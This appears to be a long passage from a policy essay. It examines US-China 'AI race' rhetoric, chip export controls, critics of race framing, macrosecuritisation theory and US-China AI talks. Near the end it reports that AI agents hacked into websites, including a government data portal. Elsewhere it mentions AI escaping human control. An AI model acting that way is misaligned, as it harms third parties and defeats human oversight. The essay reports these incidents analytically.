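China also regulates its AI companies. Since August 2023, anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to follow national measures that require lawful training data and output that upholds "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as a general chatbot can, its provider must also complete a government security assessment and register its algorithm, which in practice companies do before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Under guidance issued that year, providers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and check that the model answers at least 90% of a sample acceptably. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

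No American law in 2025 required developers to get government approval before launching a chatbot. China did require it, the kind of rule Altman called disastrous, and Chinese developers still stayed within months of the frontier. Those developers complained mainly about a shortage of chips.

The best reply is that China's rules mostly govern what a model tells the Chinese public, and exempt companies and laboratories that develop AI without offering it to that public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model and test it internally before most of these rules apply, whereas an American law on frontier safety would regulate development itself. China also has one national regulator for these services, and a government that wants its companies to win can relax its own rules. OpenAI's point about enforcement also still holds, because a state attorney general can do little about a DeepSeek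 model that Americans have already downloaded.

So the claim that Chinese companies face no drag is false, though they may well face less in frontier research. Nobody has measured the difference, and a fair comparison would have to include the burdens of Chinese censorship and American litigation. Even if the reply is right, it supports relief only from rules that slow frontier development. It does not support getting rid of all 781 bills counted as "AI-related", a label broad enough to include rules on deepfakes or hiring.

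### Exports as the way to win

Smith gave the committee the fullest version of the export argument. He wrote that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, which changes nearly every industry, and that the countries that gained most from such technologies were often those that adopted them fastest and most widely, rather than those that invented them. Technology markets also have network effects, meaning that a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, so an early lead in customers tends to grow. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States and 18% in China. Smith concluded that the "number-one factor" deciding the race would be whose technology the other 78% adopted.

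On this view, when an export ban stops an American company from selling to a customer, the customer buys from a competitor, who uses the money to improve. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, warned that countries without access to American platforms would adopt alternatives that are less advanced now but "will mature over time".

The immediate target was the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration moved to rescind that May. It capped the number of advanced chips that many countries, including Poland, India, Israel and Switzerland, could buy. Cruz and Cantwell had both urged Biden not to adopt it. Smith wanted to drop the caps but keep the security standards for data centres. OpenAI proposed keeping the rule's three tiers but moving more countries into the top one and leaving China in the bottom one, with no access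 to American AI.

Smith's main evidence was Huawei, the Chinese company whose subsidised telecoms equipment became the backbone of many countries' networks. He concluded that whoever arrives first is hard to displace. But by his own account, Western companies such as Lucent, Ericsson and Nokia had arrived first and defined the international standards, and Huawei overtook them anyway. Its rise is better evidence that low prices and state finance win customers than that an early lead lasts. A phone network is also harder to replace than an AI model, which a customer can often swap for another by changing some software. Chips are harder to switch than models, though they become outdated within a few years.

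The risk that frustrated buyers will turn to China also depends on whether China has chips to sell. Smith said in 2025 that China was starting to offer developing countries subsidised access to "scarce" chips. If the projections for Huawei that Anthropic cited were right, few of those countries could have switched to Chinese chips at scale. The argument for more exports gets stronger as China produces more chips.

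### Two finish lines

Amodei and Sacks both call AI a race but disagree about exports because they define winning differently. In the race Aschenbrenner described, a country wins by being first to build AI far more capable than people, so every chip sold to a rival brings that rival closer to winning.

Sacks judges the race by how widely American technology is used. At the June conference he said that if it made up 80% of global computing power in five years, "that means that we won". CIO Dive quoted the reverse case, in which Huawei is everywhere with 80% of the market and America has lost. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior adviser on AI policy, said that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). By this measure, selling chips abroad helps America win. Krishnan suggested measuring market share by tokens, the small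 pieces of text that models process, though those running on Chinese systems are hard to count.

Whether it matters more to invent AI first or to get it widely used depends mostly on what one expects AI to become. If it spreads like electricity, being a year late with an invention matters little compared with being slow to use it. If AI can soon do most of the work of improving itself, a year's lead could matter more than any number of customers. Calling AI development a race doesn't settle that question, which is one reason the term can be used to support such different policies.

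Market share is also ambiguous, because it can be measured in chips, models or applications. The Action Plan aimed to make American products the world's standard in all three. But if a Chinese company buys 100,000 Nvidia chips and uses them to run a Chinese model for customers in Africa, America gains share in chips and loses it in models. At the event where Krishnan spoke, Amodei argued that chip sales to China defeat their own purpose because they improve the Chinese models that compete with American ones. Krishnan replied that the sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its development. Both could be right, because Amodei was describing the effect on models and Krishnan the effect on chips.

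In 2025, most of the administration's allies saw wide adoption as a reason to sell to everyone except China. "I think restricting China makes sense," Sacks said in an interview quoted in Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*, and added that America had to win the rest of the world. The Action Plan made the same distinction. Its export chapter, reproduced in the public AI policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), offered complete packages of American hardware and software to countries that joined an American "AI alliance". It also called for denying adversaries advanced computing, checking where chips were, and placing new controls on parts of chip-making machines.

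Senator Scott rejected this measure of winning at the December 2026 hearing, saying the race "is not simply about market share", according to Hendrix's transcript.

### Selling to China as well

Jensen Huang extends the export argument to China. He told investors in 2025 that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad", as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) recounts. He argues that if Chinese developers can buy American chips, they will come to depend on them, largely because of software. Programmers write AI code for Nvidia's chips using a system called CUDA, and moving that code to another company's chips takes time and money. A ban would push Chinese developers to switch, and they could then offer the rest of the world a complete alternative.

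Nvidia would profit from such sales, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A bigger problem is that China's government can restrict them too. Axios reported in September 2025 that Beijing had told Chinese technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. Washington later approved sales of the H200, a powerful chip though not Nvidia's best, but Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted some of those sales. Beijing's resistance suggests that its officials share Huang's view that American chips hold back Chinese chipmakers. It also means that Washington cannot create the dependence just by permitting sales.

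Huang said in December 2025 that Nvidia could not sell China degraded chips because "they won't accept that", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). So to keep Chinese developers on American hardware, the United States would have to sell them chips close to its best. Those chips would also help Chinese models the most, including any that the army uses. A supporter of sales has to believe that Chinese developers' reliance on American hardware is worth more than the computing power they gain, and that it would last once Chinese chips could replace Nvidia's.

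## The case that the race is exaggerated by those who gain from it

Nvidia, like many other companies, would profit from the policy it recommends for winning the race. Critics of race framing have collected such cases for years. They claim that the framing is inaccurate, that its promoters profit from it, and that it can become true by leading countries to race. These claims are easy to confuse, but any of them could be right without the others. For example, a company can profit from warning of a race that really is under way, and people who sincerely but wrongly believe there is a race can start one.

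### How the criticism developed

In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh treated talk of a race and an actual race as separate dangers. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that the risk of conflict might grow. They thought the language reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing ambitions to lead the world in AI, and did not say that anyone had invented the race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, repeated the warning and argued that a race makes precautions less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

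The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argued in 2023 that industry and national security figures were using the race to resist competition and privacy rules and to win public support for AI development. Two years later, in *AI Arms Race 2.0*, it found that they were using the framing to support subsidies, direct investment and export controls as well as deregulation. It also noted that the framing now harmed the industry as well as helping it, because the export controls closed a huge market to companies such as Nvidia.

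Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025). He concluded that the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, and intends to use it to gain lasting dominance, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He disputed what Americans say China is doing, but he called it plausible that AI would at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes the passage in which he says this.

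*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) is mainly about three risks of a race between the United States and China. The United States might lose, the race might set off a war, or both countries might lose control of the AI they had built. The three philosophers and political scientists think that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, "at any rate in public", and that American policy should avoid provoking it.

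These works are less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper and wrote the 2025 one, and Rendall and his co-authors rely partly on him for their account of China. If he has misread Chinese policy, much of this literature shares the mistake.

### Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, leaves open whether there is a race and asks whether a country that believes it is in one should give up its safety rules. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it should. In its full form, the belief is that gaining a month on rivals always does more for national security than oversight could by reducing risk.

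Abiri identifies three assumptions behind it, and rejects them all:

1. A lead gained through deregulation will last.
2. Safety rules slow innovation down substantially.
3. Getting ahead makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers of unregulated AI.

Abiri argues that a lead would not last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He sees no sense in permanently giving up safety for an advantage that disappears in months. But OpenAI also gave a narrow lead as its reason for wanting fewer rules. The two disagree about whether leads are about to start compounding. Abiri's figures come from a period when people still did most AI research, so they are good evidence that rivals could catch up then, but weaker evidence about a period in which the leader's AI does much of the work of improving itself.

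Abiri claims more than he needs to about the cost of rules. He argues that good regulation often helps innovation, and says environmental standards created the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Standards may have helped, but so did subsidies and cheaper batteries. A review he cites found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. That finding is enough for his argument, because a rule that costs little doesn't have to increase innovation to justify its cost.

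Abiri's best argument concerns the third assumption. If a model can help a small group make a biological weapon, the country that built the model is exposed too, and being ahead of China doesn't protect it. Abiri mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA as one safeguard. The laboratories that sell DNA would do the screening, so it need not slow AI developers. This is a strong reason to keep rules aimed at particular dangers, but not to keep every state rule on AI.

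### In what sense the race is inaccurate

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that American companies were racing each other to AGI. They accepted that the United States and China were rivals in AI and would remain so for now, but denied that China's leaders had made AGI a national priority.

Other critics dispute the idea of a finish line. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) calls the contest a convenient fiction, arguing that innovations spread so quickly that a research lead is largely meaningless. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that if American laboratories reached superintelligence, Chinese ones could probably follow closely, as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* also argues that neither country can achieve true technological dominance.

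These objections don't fit together well. If a lead hardly matters, it makes little difference whether Beijing is seeking one. Rendall and his co-authors worry about a race largely because superintelligence might give its owner overwhelming power, or gain that power itself. A reader can think that this power is imaginary, or that it is real and China isn't yet competing for it. The second view is much less reassuring, because China could decide to compete later.

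Evidence about intentions is also limited, because a secret programme would not appear in published plans. But such a programme would need a great deal of computing power in one place, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) found no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise computing power. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has not consistently acted like a country in such a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. They also see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race.

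David Sacks's definition of winning, though, makes selling chips the way a country competes. The critics' evidence counts against the claim that China is sprinting to superintelligence, but it largely doesn't address the contest for markets. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that Washington has misunderstood the rivalry, yet it credits China with 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and a dominant position in open-source models. Its account implies that the rivalry is real but that the United States is preparing for the wrong kind of competition.

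### Who has used the framing, and for what

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, appeared before the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of the site's users. He called Chinese internet companies a real strategic and competitive threat. He said Americans would fall behind Chinese competitors working under different rules if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. An Associated Press photographer photographed his notes, which, according to the AI Now Institute, included the answer "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case a senator proposed breaking up Facebook.

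The argument became more organised as Congress took up competition law. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that four antitrust bills posed dangers to national security. Twelve former senior defence officials then signed a letter making a similar argument. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that the big technology companies funded or were linked to. None of the four bills became law, though the industry had many other arguments against them.

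The Biden administration rejected this reasoning in an executive order that July, which said the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. China was meanwhile taking antitrust action against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, which weakened the argument that America had to leave its largest companies alone because China did.

Transformer, which also collects later cases, cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This is the closest the record comes to a finding that the threat was made up, but it comes from one unnamed official, as reported by the New Yorker and cited by Transformer.

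Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post the day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025. It told the new president that "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Scale AI supplies data and software for AI systems, and had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Wang had also told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Wang wanted more funding, but the military also had its own reasons to ask for it.

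Leopold Aschenbrenner also benefited financially from the subject. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, he started a hedge fund of the same name that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer put its size at over $1.5 billion.

Transformer has interests too, and discloses them. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also supports the journalism centre where the article's author works. It might welcome an attack on the case for light regulation. But it has also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, research organisations that the article credits with shaping Biden's chip policy, so the author was partly criticising the foundation's other grantees. She based much of the article on a paper she wrote with Transformer's editor and two researchers,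 including Ó hÉigeartaigh.

Companies have cited China in support of many different requests, such as keeping their mergers, using people's faces, selling to the army, training on copyrighted books and building power plants. Transformer also mentions the campaign against California's SB 1047 and the industry's spending on elections. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that the open secret in Washington was to "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

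That remark overstates what the race framing can do. Biden's officials used it to restrict chip sales, and Trump's used it to justify expanding them. Talk of a race continued while the policy reversed, so it cannot explain the reversal on its own. Silicon Valley companies may have persuaded Washington that it was in a race, but they wanted different policies. Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers, so export controls are good for its business, while Nvidia loses customers to them.

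### Older racial fears

Kerry McInerney argued in 2024 that the idea of an AI arms race with China also draws on older racial fears. From the late nineteenth century, many Europeans and Americans believed that Asian peoples would overwhelm the West, a fear known as the "yellow peril". American politicians used this fear to justify keeping Chinese immigrants out. McInerney sees the same fear in accounts of AI as a clash between civilisations.

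The clearest signs of exaggeration are claims about the Chinese people rather than their government. A common argument in Washington is that Chinese companies have an advantage because their society cares less about privacy. The AI Now Institute answers with examples of Chinese consumers and workers who have resisted technology such as facial recognition in housing estates. Its 2019 report, quoted in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), had already noted a nationalist assumption that America would build better values into AI than China would.

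Racial history helps explain why an audience might accept a weakly supported claim about China, as Balzacq's version of securitisation theory would predict. It is only a partial explanation, because Americans used much the same language about the Soviet Union, and a good test would compare the two cases. It also doesn't answer Amodei's argument, which is about what the Chinese Communist Party has done. Many of the victims he cites are Uyghurs, who are Chinese citizens.

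### What a motive proves

Supporters of race framing can reply that a claim isn't false just because the speaker profits from it. They are right, and most of the critics agree. Both Transformer and Rendall et al. accept that some advocates are sincere. Zuckerberg's notes show that he had prepared an answer about China, but he may have believed it.

A speaker's interest in a claim still matters when listeners cannot check it themselves. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats. Few people could check Altman's reported claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project. A claim that Chinese models are close to American ones is easier to check, because anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release. Officials who know that a speaker stands to gain from a claim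 should ask for evidence and treat the claim as unproven if they get none.

A real threat also doesn't justify everything a company requests in its name. Even if China is racing, it would take a separate argument to show that Facebook should keep Instagram or that AI developers shouldn't pay authors. Abiri's work assumes the race is real and examines the remedy, so his conclusions don't depend on anyone's motives.

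### How the framing could make itself true

Sincere fear can start a race as easily as exaggeration by those who stand to gain from one. The usual explanation is the *security dilemma*, in which one country takes a precaution, a rival mistakes it for preparation to attack and responds in kind, and the first country takes that response as proof that its fear was justified. Both can end up less safe even though neither wanted a fight.

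AI makes such mistakes more likely. Rendall and his co-authors point out that governments can count planes and missiles but have no comparable way to count AI capabilities. The same data centre can serve a hospital or an army. Each government therefore has to guess what the other is doing, and stories about the other's intentions affect the guess.

The payoffs below, invented for illustration, show how a guess can lead to a race. Each pair lists the American result first, and higher numbers are better.

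| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country's payoff is 4 if both hold back, 3 if it alone races, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. The United States should therefore race only if it thinks the chance that China will race is above one in three. If it puts that chance at 20%, holding back is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 on average and racing is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, so it should hold back. If speeches and advertisements then raise the estimate to 50%, holding back is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so the United States races.

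Nothing in China has changed so far. But once China sees the United States racing, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races too. Each country now gets 2 when it could have had 4. Americans who predicted a Chinese race will seem right, and their doubters will have trouble proving that the prediction caused China to race.

The example works only if mutual restraint is worth more than winning alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, describing the race as its supporters see it, give winning alone a 4 and mutual restraint a 3. With those payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so how China is portrayed makes no difference. People who expect superintelligence to deliver control of the world will probably rank winning alone first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a lone winner might lose control of its own AI, which is a reason to rank mutual restraint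 first. The claim that race framing is self-fulfilling therefore depends on views about the technology as well as about politics.

There is some evidence that the spiral has started. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's response as a "snowball effect", and warns that a cornered China may look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. But China is responding to the controls, and would probably have done so whatever US officials had said. Its drive to make its own chips also began before the controls expanded.

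There is less evidence about the effect of the race language itself. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Altman had reportedly told officials seven years earlier that China had one, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of such a project there in 2025. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai that July when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, one Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark matches the mechanism the critics describe, but it is one person's account and doesn't show that any Chinese official changed a decision.

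## The case for treating AI as a danger to all countries

Some of the people most worried about AI think the United States and China have more to fear from the technology than from each other. A terrorist could use AI to make a biological weapon, or people could lose control of AI much more capable than they are. Either disaster would harm both countries, whichever was ahead in AI. Rendall and colleagues therefore want the United States to work on AI safety both alone and with other countries.

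### Why countries rarely unite against a common danger

This argument treats humanity as the referent object (the thing to be protected), so persuading governments to accept the argument would be a macrosecuritisation. Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) added this concept to the Copenhagen theory, which had concentrated on states and similar groups. Such groups easily cast each other as threats, but someone who speaks for all of humanity struggles to find an audience, possibly because humanity, unlike a nation, has no outsiders to define itself against.

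Macrosecuritisation can also seek to protect a civilisation or a set of beliefs, such as the West or socialism during the Cold War. In practice, this may look much like ordinary rivalry between states. Aschenbrenner's appeal on behalf of the "free world" is close to this type. *Against Aschenbrenner* counts 31 mentions of national security in his essay and 6 of humanity.

Shortly before he died in 2023, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears finished a dissertation on why these efforts fail. According to its abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, no world authority can declare a threat to humanity and then act on it, so the great powers decide. Some people tell their leaders that a technology endangers everybody and states must restrain themselves together, while others say that a rival with the technology endangers the nation, which must get ahead.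 Macrosecuritisation fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". Sears thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, how much influence each side had at home, and what leaders believed about the threats.

The atomic bomb is his clearest example. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the UN, under which countries would have handed nuclear technology to an international organisation with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Studies that Hatz reviews blame the plan's failure on Cold War tension, fears of losing sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted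 to stop the bomb from spreading.

*Against Aschenbrenner* counts at least partial success in macrosecuritising four of the ten dangers it says Sears examined: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons. But *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) concludes that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons has succeeded.

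They can disagree about the same history because it is unclear what counts as success. Sears's definition of failure includes any response too weak to make humanity safe, so governments that fully accepted a threat but signed an inadequate treaty would still fail. A researcher who uses this definition also has to judge how great the danger really is, which the original theory did not require. Saying that macrosecuritisation succeeds when the great powers agree explains little, because their agreement is most of what success means. Sears's three conditions are more useful because a researcher can examine them before knowing the outcome.

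Timing may be another obstacle. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears's work, discusses the atomic bomb. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. President Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments already depended on nuclear deterrence.

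*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary for a general audience, adds that deterrence may be a good gamble for each generation of leaders, because it makes major wars rarer and leaves most of the risk to later generations. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, a president who serves four years faces a risk of about 4%, but the risk over a century is about 63%. The author thinks AI may present the same temptation and borrows an analogy from Yudkowsky and Soares, two writers who expect superintelligence to kill everyone. In their analogy, AI companies climb a ladder in the dark, and each rung except the top one brings them five times as much money. Nobody knows where the top is, but if anyone reaches it, the ladder explodes and kills everybody.

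### Scientists who speak for humanity

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023 calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as a threat-based macrosecuritisation because it presents AI as a danger to humanity's survival and compares it to dangers that have justified exceptional measures.

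That classification is debatable. The sentence uses the word "risk" and includes no specific measures. A government could agree with every word and do no more than fund some research. This vagueness makes the statement easy to support, but someone's support reveals little about which measures they would accept.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from China and Western countries, produced more detailed statements in Oxford in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. In the Beijing statement, the scientists warned that unsafe AI might pose catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes" and proposed technical research combined with "a prudent international governance regime". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call these statements risk-based macrosecuritisation, since the scientists treated all of humanity as endangered but wanted governments to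 manage the danger without emergency powers. Governments could start on this approach without first agreeing that there was an emergency.

*Against Aschenbrenner* credits scientists with some success in influencing decisions on the ozone hole, nuclear winter and climate change, but notes that supporters of national control outmanoeuvred them over atomic energy in the 1940s. In Sears's account, the governments of the great powers are the most important audience, and scientists can agree across borders without persuading any of them.

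### What 25 American texts can support

These statements are among the 25 texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded. They searched US government websites for documents that discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, and added texts from technical organisations, independent experts, CNN and The New York Times. They tagged passages with 30 codes, some from securitisation theory and others added after a first reading, then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

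Their contrast between Biden's order, with its emphasis on regulation, and the more military report of the National Security Commission rests on only two documents. The combinations of codes cover the whole collection. Regulation appeared with risk 66 times and with threat only 7 times, but the researchers also coded risk about three times as often as threat. Dividing each count by the total for risk, threat or adversary gives a fairer comparison:

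| Appearances together, per 100 codings of: | Risk | Threat | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 5.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Militarisation | 2.4 | 2.9 | 7.1 |

Passages about an adversary were far more likely to mention military matters than regulation. The difference was much smaller for passages about a threat. Naming an enemy may therefore matter more than sounding alarmed, although some of these counts are tiny, with regulation and adversary appearing together only once.

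It is also unclear which commission report they coded. They date it to 2019, and their bibliography lists the interim report from that November. But 696 references to China would be a lot for an interim report and less surprising in the final report, which runs to more than 700 pages. The final report came out in March 2021, when Biden was president. This matters because they suggest that threat language may have been more common under Trump, whose first term ended that January. They call the evidence on this point inconclusive, and note that Trump's 2020 order on AI in government was mostly about indirect consequences.

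The researchers chose government documents that discussed security or risk, so the study can't show how often American officials discuss AI in those terms. They counted the International Dialogues among US-based organisations, despite the Chinese participants. They also don't report whether a second person coding the passages would have reached similar results. The study is better evidence that several ways of talking about AI exist in the United States than of how common each one is.

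### National measures that protect other countries

Sears presented protecting the nation and protecting humanity as competing aims. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the two aims can also support each other, depending on what a government fears and what it does about it.

If the United States worries that terrorists will use AI to develop biological weapons, it could require AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and DNA suppliers to screen orders more strictly. Officials might do this only to protect Americans, but preventing an epidemic would also protect people in China. Many governments have the same motive, because none of them wants private groups to be able to use force on that scale.

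In their other example, the United States would make AI companies improve the security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it. The purpose might be to keep the weights from China, but the same defences would keep them from criminals and terrorists. China would lose the chance to steal the weights but would be safer from others who might misuse them. The benefit to everyone else depends on how far freely available models lag behind the protected ones, since a terrorist who can download a similar model has no need to steal one.

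A government could also respond to the same rival by building AI weapons or spending more to get ahead. Other countries would then have reason to do the same, to take less care and to avoid agreements that might hold them back. In an extreme case, a country might attack a rival's data centres before it could finish a decisive AI system.

One way to tell these measures apart is to ask whether a government would be pleased if its rival did the same. The United States should welcome Chinese limits on AI's use in biology and Chinese protection against theft by terrorists, but it wouldn't welcome better Chinese AI weapons.

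Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that national action can prepare the way for international agreement, because a government can direct its own agencies more easily than it can negotiate with dozens of other governments. They cite biological weapons, which states gave up for reasons of national security before they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The precedent is encouraging, but the Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which shows how much such an agreement depends on checking compliance.

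*Against Aschenbrenner* is much more pessimistic. It argues that once leaders see AI supremacy as essential to national survival, they will speed up and rule out the most promising ways to reduce the danger, such as a moratorium or a single international project. This is plausible for measures that would make a country lose its lead, but less convincing for limits on biological capabilities, which a country can adopt while still racing. People who think misuse is the main danger can therefore expect more from national security policy than people who think everyone needs to slow down.

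### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

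It is hard to tell how much the renaming changed. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". But GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* included a government statement that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Both can be true only if the institute had previously done little work on those subjects.

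The Trump administration renamed the American institute that June, but for nearly the opposite reason. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to CIO Dive. His department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and left it inside NIST. The centre would still study security threats. Its priorities included cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and foreign influence through adversaries' AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

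Observers disagreed about what the change to the US AI Safety Institute meant. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risks and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name.

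Kyle embraced the language of security and Lutnick complained about its misuse, but they listed much the same dangers. The names therefore seem to have mattered less than the dangers both governments already took seriously. Security language probably helps protect work on weapons and hacking from political attack. It offers less protection to work on bias, and AI escaping human control is hard to describe as a security threat because it could happen without any enemy or criminal.

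Describing AI as a security issue also attracts the armed forces. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) took the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign of growing interest in military uses of frontier AI. It warned that weaknesses in these models could themselves endanger national security.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), two of the institute's researchers, develop this argument at length in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They point out that during the nuclear arms race, American engineers worked out how to set limits on acceptable risk. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He thought experts in a democracy should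 measure risks and let society decide which ones to accept. No government has set comparable limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and safety organisations have set their own standards instead, and have used the AI arms race and the fear of extinction to hurry unreliable AI into military use.

Their criticism is stronger against talk of an arms race than against warnings of extinction. People who think AI could kill everyone have an obvious reason to want strict limits, and the Center for AI Safety's statement gives armies no reason to hurry. The practical problem with warnings of extinction is that nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance of losing control of future AI, whereas an engineer can compare an estimate of deaths from a reactor with Starr's limit.

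### Washington and Beijing talk about AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Within days he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He also announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies.

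Countries that distrust each other can still benefit from an incident channel. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents did this to Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might think it was under deliberate attack, and officials in Washington would need a way to explain. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported this argument by the researcher Christopher LaRoche. It also quoted the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line.

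On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries planned to use the dialogue to discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to preserve human control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

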